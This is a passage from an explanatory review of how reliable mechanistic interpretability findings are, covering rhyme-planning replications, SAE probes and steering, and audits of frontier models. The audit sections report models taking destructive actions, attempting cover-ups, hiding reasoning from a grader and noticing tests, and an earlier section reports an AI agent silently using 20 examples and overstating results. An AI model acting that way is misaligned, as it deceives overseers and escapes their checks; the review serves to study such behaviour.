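| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
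| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

All seven combinations had a single effective position, as in Anthropic's experiment, so the first claim held up. But only the effects in the top two rows would change what the model writes. In the fourth row, the probability rose 157-fold but was still below one in 200,000. Jacopin recommends reporting the probabilities themselves, because a large ratio can hide a negligible effect.

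The effective position was also in the wrong place for planning. In six combinations it was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, and in the seventh, one token earlier. Jacopin then checked 444 pairings of a prompt with an alternative rhyme. In all 247 with a detectable effect, the effect peaked at the last token. Line breaks had no detectable effect anywhere.

A reviewer of an earlier version had objected that a single peak at the last token might mean very little. That token feeds directly into the choice of the next word, so pushing the model in almost any direction should have the most effect there. Jacopin tested this on the top three combinations, using ten random latents and ten random directions for each as baselines. The reviewer was largely right about the location. When random latents were tested on the word each one promotes most, the increase in probability also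 peaked at the last token in 10 out of 10 cases for Gemma, 9 for Llama and 6 for Qwen. But the random latents had smaller effects, never raising their word's probability above 0.003, compared with 0.48 for the rhyme latent in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama. In Qwen, the rhyme latent reached only 0.009, about four times the best random result.

He also ran the procedure on copies of Gemma with random or shuffled weights. In these copies, the probability rose at most 99-fold, compared with about ten-million-fold in the trained model. So the size of the effect depends on something Gemma learned, but the position of the peak mostly results from how such models produce text.

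Jacopin also looked for signs of planning. He checked whether the direction of each latent active at a line break pointed towards the coming rhyme. Such latents were not clearly more common at line breaks than in the middle of lines in any combination. In Gemma they made up 0% of active latents at line breaks and 0.28% elsewhere. He therefore found no support for the third claim either.

### Letting the model write the whole line

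The first tests gave the models little chance to plan, because only the rhyme word was missing. Jacopin therefore stopped the prompt at the end of the third line, intervened at that line break, and had the models write the whole fourth line. Including comparison runs without an intervention, he collected 8,640 lines.

The injection again changed the next word but had no clear effect on its target, the rhyme some six words later. With the 426,000-latent transcoder, Gemma began the line with "around" in 703 of 720 cases, and never did so without steering. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends on the poem's original rhyme.

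With steering, the number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. This is weak evidence of planning, because some of those lines just repeated the injected word, "around", at the end. Without lines that end in "around", the counts are 17 and 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. Jacopin also tried leaving out every line that contains "around", which changed the counts to 17 and 0. He takes this as a sign that steering removes rhymes the model would otherwise have found, but only 17 of the 720 steered lines lacked the word, which is too few to support that conclusion. Even the highest count, 38 of 720, is only about 5%, far below the 70% that Anthropic reported.

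His last test didn't use a transcoder. He wrote pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He then copied Gemma's activations at the line break, in every layer, from one poem into the other. If the activations there held the plan, the fourth line should have switched to the other poem's rhyme. It switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. The test could have detected a rate of about 1.4%. Llama rhymed too rarely on such poems to be tested this way.

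This test might miss even a successful plan. The original third line is still in the text, so Gemma can attend to that line's last word to produce a rhyme. The line break could then be only one of two sources for the rhyme, which is the overdetermination problem again. But Anthropic's injection also left the earlier text in place, and it still changed the ending in most poems. That injection may have been much stronger than a swap of natural activations, but Anthropic didn't publish its strength.

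### Why this doesn't refute the original

Jacopin reproduced the single-peaked shape of Anthropic's curve but not the mechanism the curve was meant to reveal. He has two good reasons for calling the second and third claims "not recovered" rather than "refuted".

One possible explanation is model size. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how large Claude 3.5 Haiku is, but Jacopin takes it to be 100 to 1,000 times larger than his models. Small models may be unable to plan a rhyme. His had trouble rhyming at all, with a rhyme rate of 0% on bare prompts and at most 78% after a rhyming introduction.

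The other is how he found the latents. Anthropic started from a finished line and traced backwards to the latents that had contributed to its ending. No tools existed for doing this with the open transcoders on ordinary hardware, so Jacopin searched for latents whose directions point towards rhyme words. This finds latents that make the model write a word immediately, but it could miss a latent that represents "end this line on *rabbit*", which needn't push towards "rabbit" at the start of the line. His check of every active latent used the same criterion. Only the activation swap avoids this problem, and it covers one model.

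*Latent planning emerges with scale* (2026), by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, used cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. According to Jacopin, the study reproduced rhyme planning and found that signs of it get stronger with model size. His own results differ but are compatible with this, since his largest model had 2.6 billion weights. Ameisen was also one of the researchers behind Anthropic's original claim, so the study isn't a fully independent confirmation. Running the activation swap on the 14-billion-weight model would be a good way to compare the two studies, because the swap doesn't depend on anyone's choice of latents.

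In one Qwen combination, injecting a different latent for the same purpose changed the rise in probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. The best injection strength ranged from 1 to 25 across combinations. If an experiment's strength and baseline probabilities are unpublished, anyone repeating it has to guess at such settings, and the guess can determine whether the result is positive or negative.

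Replications contain mistakes too. An earlier paper by Jacopin had presented the peak at the last token as a replication of Anthropic's result, and reported that rhyme latents were active there. But his code had been reading activations from the wrong point in the network, and at the right point they were exactly zero. So in the successful cases he had pushed the model away from one rhyme and towards another at the same time, and hadn't suppressed anything.

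### Running the code behind the papers

Reviewers rarely catch an error like that because they seldom run the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated evaluator based on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It gets a research project's plan, code, data and report. It runs the code, repeats the experiments without seeing the report, and tests whether the finding holds for a new model or new inputs. Then it fills in a pass/fail checklist.

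They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. An AI agent had produced 20 of these, of which ten tried to replicate known results and ten investigated open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories that human researchers had released with their papers. Over 90% of the 30 projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the plan, code, results and conclusions were consistent with each other.

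An AI agent made two-thirds of the projects, so these figures aren't failure rates for published research. The criteria were also strict. A project failed a check if it failed in any of three evaluation runs, and one of the "reproducibility" checks was for repetitive code. On that check, the program's verdicts matched those of human judges in only 30 to 40% of cases. Most of the other code problems were mundane, such as missing packages or lists of numbers with the wrong dimensions.

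The most common failure in the second group was giving no measure of uncertainty for the main results. All twenty AI-made projects and four of the ten human ones failed this way. That is 80% of the projects, which is enough to account for the whole 80% figure.

Some failures do threaten the findings. In one AI-made project, the report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit, although the circuit on its own had scored −4.2% of the full model's performance. In another, the agent calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this. It reported 0.66, but the correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. Among the human projects, one about erasing concepts from a model had no code for two experiments described in its paper, and one about how models track characters' beliefs included a damaged file that wouldn't open. The two experiments can't be rerun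 without their code, but that doesn't make their results false.

The evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that human judges found, and 51 that they had missed. This is a limited check because the judges were three of the paper's authors, with only one judging each project. The evaluator does seem to help with work that people skip, since judging a human-written project took the judges more than three hours on average.

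Its generalisation test is much too easy to establish whether findings replicate on other models. A finding passes if the evaluator can confirm it in at least one example on a new model, and the evaluator gets up to three attempts. All the failures on these checks were in human-written projects, partly because their code was tied to a particular type of model. In some cases, the evaluator checked only whether early layers played a broadly similar role in the new model, which the human judges thought insufficient.

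### Findings that carried over

Induction heads are probably the clearest success. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an induction head uses this to continue repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Marguerite Okafor" and later says "Marguerite" again, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor".

1. At "Okafor", a previous-token head records that the word before it was "Marguerite".
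2. At the second "Marguerite", the induction head looks for a place with that record and finds "Okafor".
3. It raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes. The heads form at similar points in training, work with the same kind of partner head, and tend to be at similar relative depths. Researchers are less sure what the heads contribute to a model's wider abilities. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, note that induction heads appear at the same time as a jump in the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but that models rely on these heads less after memorising a task.

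Biderman and colleagues also describe a 2024 study in which Curt Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through training in Pythia models of different sizes. The general mechanisms were consistent, but the components that carried them out changed considerably. A claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" may therefore be true of only one snapshot of a model, even if other snapshots also contain something that detects indirect objects.

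So whether a finding generalises depends on which part of it one has in mind. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five dimensions:

| Dimension | What stays the same from model to model |
|---|---|
| Functional | some component does the same job |
| Developmental | it appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | it is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
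| Relational | it works with the same kinds of other components |
| Configurational | it occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, each trained from nine random seeds, and measured the heads' attention at 16 points during training. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps (two billion tokens). In larger models they appeared slightly earlier and became more specialised.

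A researcher who had studied one seed could correctly predict when such heads would appear in another, but their positions were much less predictable. In the smallest model, for instance, the heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

The correlations between training curves are weaker evidence of agreement in timing than they appear. They averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes, but any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The common starting point is better evidence. Trott also measured only where the heads direct their attention, not what they contribute to the output, so his study doesn't test the functional dimension, which he considers the minimum for calling two components the same.

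He suggests looking for mechanisms that are closely tied to predicting the next token and that researchers didn't define in advance by a human concept. Previous-token heads and induction heads meet both conditions, but a latent labelled "deception" or "coffee and its cultural significance" doesn't obviously meet either. The mechanisms that have replicated best across models are therefore rather unlike the labelled neurons and latents that draw the tea-leaf critique, so their success is only weak support for those labels.

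In Trott's terms, Ronge and colleagues found some functional agreement between Claude and Llama, because both contain latents that respond to a topic and steer the output towards it. Jacopin found a positional disagreement about rhymes, but couldn't establish whether any component in his models has the function that Anthropic described.

### Very large and private models

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may not be easier to interpret. In the human study of image networks, scale alone did not improve interpretability. In the random-network comparisons, the gap between trained and random models narrowed as models grew.

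The classic test at scale is the Chinchilla study, which is on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list. In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues studied how this 70-billion-parameter model gets from the correct answer to its letter in a multiple-choice question. The standard methods for locating components worked on a model of this size, and the researchers found a small set of attention heads and other parts. Explaining what those parts did was harder. Some heads seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "the third option". This accounted for their behaviour with the usual labels A to D, but only partly when the researchers replaced the labels with random letters.

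The newer studies of production models, on Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, come from the company that owns them. Outsiders can talk to these models, but they can't read the activations, retrain the SAE or transcoder with another seed, look at latents the company didn't show, or run a random baseline. They therefore can't reproduce or replicate the results, and can only test whether the findings generalise to open models. If a finding doesn't generalise, its defenders can always reply that the open model was too small or its transcoder too narrow. Because that reply may well be correct, as it may be for the rhymes, no outside experiment can count decisively against the original claim.

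Publishing more detail would help even if the model stayed private. Jacopin notes that Anthropic gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities for the rhyme experiment, and presented its results in interactive charts without the underlying numbers. Ronge and colleagues argue that companies have a greater duty to report failures when nobody else can audit their models.

Anthropic reported finding latents for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. It suggested that either the transcoder had missed some of the latents or Claude doesn't always plan. Only someone with access to Claude's activations can find out which is right.

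## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

Researchers can test a latent's label by using it in a practical task, without knowing the model's true features or repeating its training. If a latent represents coffee, its activation should help find texts about coffee, and increasing that activation should make the model write about coffee. Success at either task is evidence for the label, because a label unrelated to the latent would lead to success only by luck.

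Researchers can show that a latent has a particular effect by comparing it with random latents, as Jacopin did with rhymes. But to show that the latent was worth the effort of finding, they have to compare it with the simplest alternative. In 2024 Stephen Casper, who had asked for useful results in his earlier essays, criticised SAE demonstrations for leaving out such baselines.

A latent's label can be correct even if a simpler method does better on a practical task. For example, a latent correctly labelled "coffee" may detect fewer texts about coffee than a search for the word, which takes almost no compute.

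### Probes built from latents

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison on detection. It covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. It compared ordinary probes, which learn the answer from all of a layer's activations, with SAE probes, which used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. Most of the work was on Gemma-2-9B.

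Latents are calculated from the layer's activations, so they can't contain information that an ordinary probe lacks. They may help because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has fewer misleading patterns to learn. This should matter most when the training data are poor, so the researchers cut the number of training examples to as few as two, made one answer rare, and flipped up to half the training labels.

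To avoid favoring a method that scored well by chance, they also simulated a practitioner choosing whichever of five ordinary methods scored best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the choices and measured the change on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. In the tests with flipped labels, the validation data were also wrong, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary one and again found no advantage.

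The researchers expected SAE probes to do better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar inputs, but ordinary probes did better overall on eight tasks that tested this. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Its label described mentions of living rooms, which was too broad because the latent mostly detected the English words.

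On a task about Italy, another latent scored 0.989 by itself, even though its label, "names of researchers and scientific authors", was wrong. Success in probing is therefore better evidence that a latent is useful than that its label is correct.

An Anthropic team had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When they applied the Anthropic approach to 60 datasets, the share of comparisons that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also let the ordinary probes learn which tokens to attend to. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" and that the improvements disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

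### Detecting harmful intent

Before giving SAEs lower priority in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on a task that matters for safety. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but only asked, for example, how many words it had.

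The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new harmless disguises. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

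The SAE had also discarded relevant information. On the training data, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored less than 0.001 below one trained on the original activations, but on the unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower. Small reconstruction errors can therefore reduce performance considerably when the prompts differ from the training data.

Because the ordinary probe was nearly perfect, an SAE could at best have matched it. In the discussion that followed, a member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that the size of the gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues are less sure of the cause. The SAE may have missed a concept that the model has, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, only a mixture of danger, violence and other things that a linear probe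 can add up. In the second case, the latents could all have accurate labels and still make a poor detector.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. He says these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, and that this could be false however good the SAE is. He thinks a fairer test would let people read the latents' labels and choose which latents the probe may use.

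Without needing examples labelled by gender, people in Marks's group had switched off latents that looked related to gender in the biased profession classifiers from the SAEBench audit. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also does well, so the task is easier than it first seemed. He still thinks the approach could work where nobody can collect data that separate the wanted cue from the unwanted one. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common, given how much effort interpretability itself takes.

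Marks's argument counters the broad conclusion that SAE latents are meaningless, but it gives less support to the case for using SAEs. DeepMind changed its priorities because of several failures by different groups and the difficulty of finding a good success.

### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Potts helped to make, tested both detection and steering on four layers of two Gemma models. It took 500 concepts for each layer from the published labels of SAE latents. AxBench therefore tests the labels as well as the SAEs, since it measures whether a latent can detect and produce what its label describes.

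For detection, a language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including difficult cases that used a related word in another sense. For steering, a language model judged the answers to ordinary instructions from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept earns nothing. These are the averages over the four layers:

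| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with 144 examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

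The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers chose the latent. Choosing by example rather than by label raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 on texts not used to make the choice. The SAEs therefore contained good detectors for most of these concepts, but choosing by label often led the researchers to worse ones. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labelling, which favours single words over broader ideas.

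The word-count result casts doubt on the detection test itself. Counting words did about as well as the better-chosen latents without using Gemma's internals. A detector that matches it may be picking up only vocabulary, including verbal habits of the language model that wrote the texts.

Better detection didn't lead to better steering. The linear probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst at steering, and the better-chosen latents steered slightly worse than the ones chosen by label. The texts on which a direction is active are therefore weak evidence of what the direction does. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that soft-frozen SAEs edited facts about as well as trained ones, so steering results don't establish what a single direction means either.

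Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. The difference between averages is a closer comparison for the SAE, since both methods push the activations in one direction. It scored 0.239 against the SAE's 0.165, a much smaller lead than prompting had, and both scores were poor.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) is a partial rebuttal that kept the SAEs but replaced the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a latent that was often active in posts with the tag and seldom active in others. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs for each forum. They also tuned the steering strength for each pair, which is sensible given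 how fragile steering was on Llama.

On several forums, SAEs scored close to AxBench's LoRA result, though still below prompting. They scored nearly as well as prompting on whether the concept appeared in the text. The results changed little when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering latents by their effect on the output, so in these cases a latent's activity was a fairly good guide to that effect.

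This supports the view that bad labels were part of the problem in AxBench. It doesn't show that a typical latent steers well, because the method keeps only the best pairs. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used the old labels. Prompting scored higher on the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatic labels, and LoRA might have improved too.

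They describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful for checking labels than for running a product.

### Finding things nobody was looking for

SAEs may be most useful for suggesting hypotheses because, unlike probes, they don't require someone to name the concept first. Both probing studies found examples of this use.

While checking which SAE latents separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues found one that responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, and only harmless prompts were questions, so a probe could have succeeded by using punctuation. The team removed this difference and others like it before running the comparison, so some of the ordinary probe's good performance came from using the SAE to clean the data.

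Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing. An SAE latent for full stops separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They also found the flaw without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active.

A third case is more favourable to SAEs. In a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent often disagreed with the official labels. A panel of three language models classified 25% of those labels as wrong. An ordinary probe also found many of the errors, but the latent was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because the probe had learned some of the errors.

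Labels don't have to be very reliable for this kind of work. If the label "question marks" is wrong, a researcher can find out in a few minutes by reading some prompts. But another method might have suggested the same hypothesis with less effort. In an exercise Marks describes, teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model, and searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good baseline.

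### Audits of frontier models

Anthropic now uses interpretability when it assesses new models for release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's testing, analyzes the model's internals during destructive actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, these tools revealed features related to concealment and strategic manipulation. In the later system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly claims that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out.

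A person reading a log of a model deleting files without permission can also see the transgression. A latent labelled "transgressive action" may be active there only because the log describes one. To support a claim about the model's awareness, auditors need evidence that isn't already in the text. The institute describes a more promising case from training, in which the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but wrote nothing about it in its scratchpad. Such a finding is harder to confirm, though, because there is no written reasoning to compare it with.

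Even an accurate label does not show how a latent affects the model's behaviour. The Mythos Preview card has a section on the "dual role" of "transgressive action" features. In a hypothetical case, a latent labelled "security risk" could be part of a plan to exploit a weakness or a warning that makes the model more careful. The label would pass every prediction test in both cases, because the latent would be active whenever the model meets a security risk.

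Suppressing the latent would help tell the two apart. If the model then became more aggressive, the latent had probably been restraining its aggression, and an engineer who removed the latent because of its alarming label would have made the model more dangerous. The auditor should also suppress random latents by a similar amount, because a damaged model may behave recklessly too. The same approach applies to claims that a model knows it is being tested, and the Mythos Preview card includes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being tested.

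### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer methods don't use latents or their labels. One is the activation verbaliser, a language model that receives another model's activation and describes it in words. Its descriptions can be whole sentences about what the other model is doing, so they may capture more than a short label, but they can also be more persuasive when wrong.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* adds a check on the verbaliser. Training works as follows:

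1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record an activation.
2. The verbaliser turns the activation into a written description.
3. A second language model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.
4. Training adjusts both language models so that the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original.

The pair resembles an SAE that uses English text instead of latents. The descriptions start out uninformative, and Anthropic reports that they become more informative as reconstruction improves.

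A description that would fit any activation can't produce a good reconstruction, but a description can allow good reconstruction without revealing anything about the model's thinking. An activation depends on the text the model has just processed, so if the verbaliser recovers and repeats that text, the reconstructor may be able to work out most of the activation from it. The verbaliser could also add a guess about the model's motives that doesn't affect the reconstruction. And because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together, they could come to use words in a private way that misleads human readers.

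Audit results need to be compared with what could be inferred from the text alone. According to Noqta (2026), descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations indicated that the model suspected a test, without saying so, in about 16% of destructive coding tasks and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Claude may well have noticed the difference, but benchmark prompts often look artificial, and a verbaliser that recovers the prompt from the activation might recognise a test by itself and attribute the suspicion to Claude. If another language model, given only the prompts, flagged the same ones as tests, the descriptions would be weak evidence of what Claude suspected.

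Noqta also reports that automated auditors using the method identified a model's hidden motivation 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the baselines. This is good evidence that the method is useful if the baseline auditors could question the model as freely and had as much computing time. Auditors using the method still failed in at least 85% of cases, so it wouldn't be reassuring if one of them found no hidden motivation.

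Hidden motivations are a good subject for such tests because a model can have one that the prompt doesn't reveal. Researchers can train one of two copies of a model to have the motivation, then give both copies the same prompt. A reader who sees only the prompt can't tell which copy received it, so a verbaliser that can is using information from the activations. Anthropic has released training code and trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can run this comparison.

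### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made the larger claim, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that language models contain something that works like the global workspace proposed for the brain. Global workspace theory holds that most of what the brain does is inaccessible to us, while a small part becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning.

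Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is meant to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It measures an activation's effect on later output, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose that a small push in some direction raises the model's score for "Paris" by 0.5 in one context and 0.3 in another, and lowers it by 0.2 in a third. The average effect is +0.2, so the lens would connect that direction with "Paris". The average shows the general tendency but hides the reversed effect in the third context.

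The lens has an advantage over ordinary labels because its words come from a direction's effects on the output. No explainer has to guess a theme from excerpts, and the lens doesn't rely on the assumption that a good detector must also steer well, which failed in AxBench. But it will rank some words above others for any direction, even in a random network, so it needs a random baseline too.

A reader who sees only the prompt is a strong baseline here too. For the prompt "The capital of the country shaped like a boot is", the lens might show "Italy" before the model answers "Rome". Any reader would also think of Italy, so the word adds nothing to what we could guess, though it could still correctly describe how the model reaches its answer. A researcher could test this by replacing the "Italy" direction with the one for "France" and checking whether the answer changes to "Paris". A successful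 swap is evidence, unavailable from the prompt alone, that the model uses the intermediate step.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examined the claim from outside Anthropic. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the report's authors, and Anthropic changed the report partly in response. Most interpretability work gets less outside scrutiny before publication, but their commentary didn't repeat the experiments. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that others can apply the lens. One example can't establish whether open models have a workspace of the kind that Gurnee and colleagues describe in Claude.

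## What standards would show that an explanation is reliable

Interpretability researchers have not agreed on a standard of proof, but they have proposed several, from a 2020 guide to writing testable hypotheses to a 2026 checklist for new sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The proposals guard against different mistakes, so a researcher has to know exactly what she is claiming before choosing one.

### Claims that can fail

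In 2020 Morcos and Leavitt, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, showed how to turn a vague idea about selective neurons into one that an experiment could refute. A selective neuron responds mainly to one kind of input, such as curves. They improve the hypothesis in stages:

1. Very weak: selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work. No result could count against this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
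2. Weak: if selectivity matters, researchers should find selective neurons. This could fail, but some selective neurons will exist by chance, and finding them doesn't show that they matter.
3. Average: if a network needs selective neurons to be accurate, switching them off should lower its accuracy.
4. Strong: switching off neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. If the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, removing those directions should do more damage.

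A strong explanation specifies an experiment, the expected result, and a rival explanation that predicts a different result. A label supported only by the text excerpts that activate a latent most strongly is closer to a weak explanation.

Morcos and Leavitt based their caution on experiments. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that neurons highly selective for one class of image were no more important to a network than unselective ones. Leavitt and Morcos later trained networks with a penalty on this kind of selectivity. The penalty did little harm to performance and sometimes improved it. They needed the second experiment because switching off a neuron in a trained network shows what happens when the network loses something it learned to rely on, but not whether it had to learn it. These results concern selectivity for whole classes, though, and a neuron that detects curves needn't favour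 any one class.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often lump together as "fragility". The examples here come from studies described earlier:

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the answer varies with the sample, seed or settings | circuits that change when researchers redraw the data | more data, repeat runs, corrections for multiple tests |
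| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | a linear map applied to information stored non-linearly | report the remaining error, or permit other kinds of explanation |
| Non-identifiability: several explanations fit equally well | the two sets of clock latents | more discriminating experiments, or a report of the whole set |
| Mismatch: the measurement is about something other than the claim | a probe that reads sentiment from a BERT with random weights | a suitable random baseline, or a narrower claim |

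The remedies aren't interchangeable. A researcher could repeat the BERT experiment on a hundred new sets of film reviews and get consistent results without showing that the network had learned anything about sentiment.

For problems of that kind, the paper proposes a formal comparison with random networks. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained network and to a number of random copies, gives each explanation a score, and calculates

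    p = (1 + random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + random copies)

If the trained network were no different from the random copies, a p-value of p or lower would occur with a probability of at most p. The 1s count the trained network as a member of the group, so p can never be zero. With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is the smallest number of copies that can give a result below the usual threshold of 0.05, and only if the trained network beats them all.

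The test can't settle whether an explanation is unique. In the example with two neurons that each copy the input, "A alone" could beat every random network and still leave out B. The paper therefore also recommends that researchers report:

- the behaviour and inputs they are explaining, the kinds of explanation they considered, and their measure of error;
- how much the chosen explanation still gets wrong;
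- whether other explanations fit equally well;
- how far the result varies with seeds, data and settings;
- which random baselines they used, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal.

Under the recommendations, a researcher can still choose a task that favours her preferred explanation, for example by considering only a short list of candidates. But readers would know that the short list was an assumption.

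### Tests for circuits

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the closest existing example of such testing is *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024). That paper sets out three properties that an ideal circuit should have and a test for each.

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit alone should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse. They allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
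- Independence: after they remove the circuit, the performance of what is left should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- Minimality: every edge should matter. To find out what removing a useless edge looks like, they add random paths to the circuit and then delete edges from those paths. An original edge has to matter more than 90% of these.

They tried the tests on six published circuits. The two synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model by hand, passed every test. Of the four found in trained models, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. The two from GPT-2 Small, one for working out who receives something and one for choosing a later year, failed all three tests. About half the edges of the later-year circuit could be removed without making it less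 faithful to the model.

Each of those two circuits still imitated the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges did. The standard was that a circuit should beat a random one at least 90% of the time. To pass at the 0.05 level, it had to beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than passing this comparison, because it means only that the test detected no fault. With too few inputs, a poor circuit could pass, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens. The equivalence test also counts wins but ignores their size, so a circuit that is slightly better half the time and much worse the other half would pass.

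All of these tests concern performance, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a higher standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. This is the right standard for anyone who thinks a network runs one particular algorithm and wants to know which. But it needs restrictions on how researchers match steps to activations, since Sutter and colleagues could match an algorithm even to random networks.

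### Which test goes with which claim

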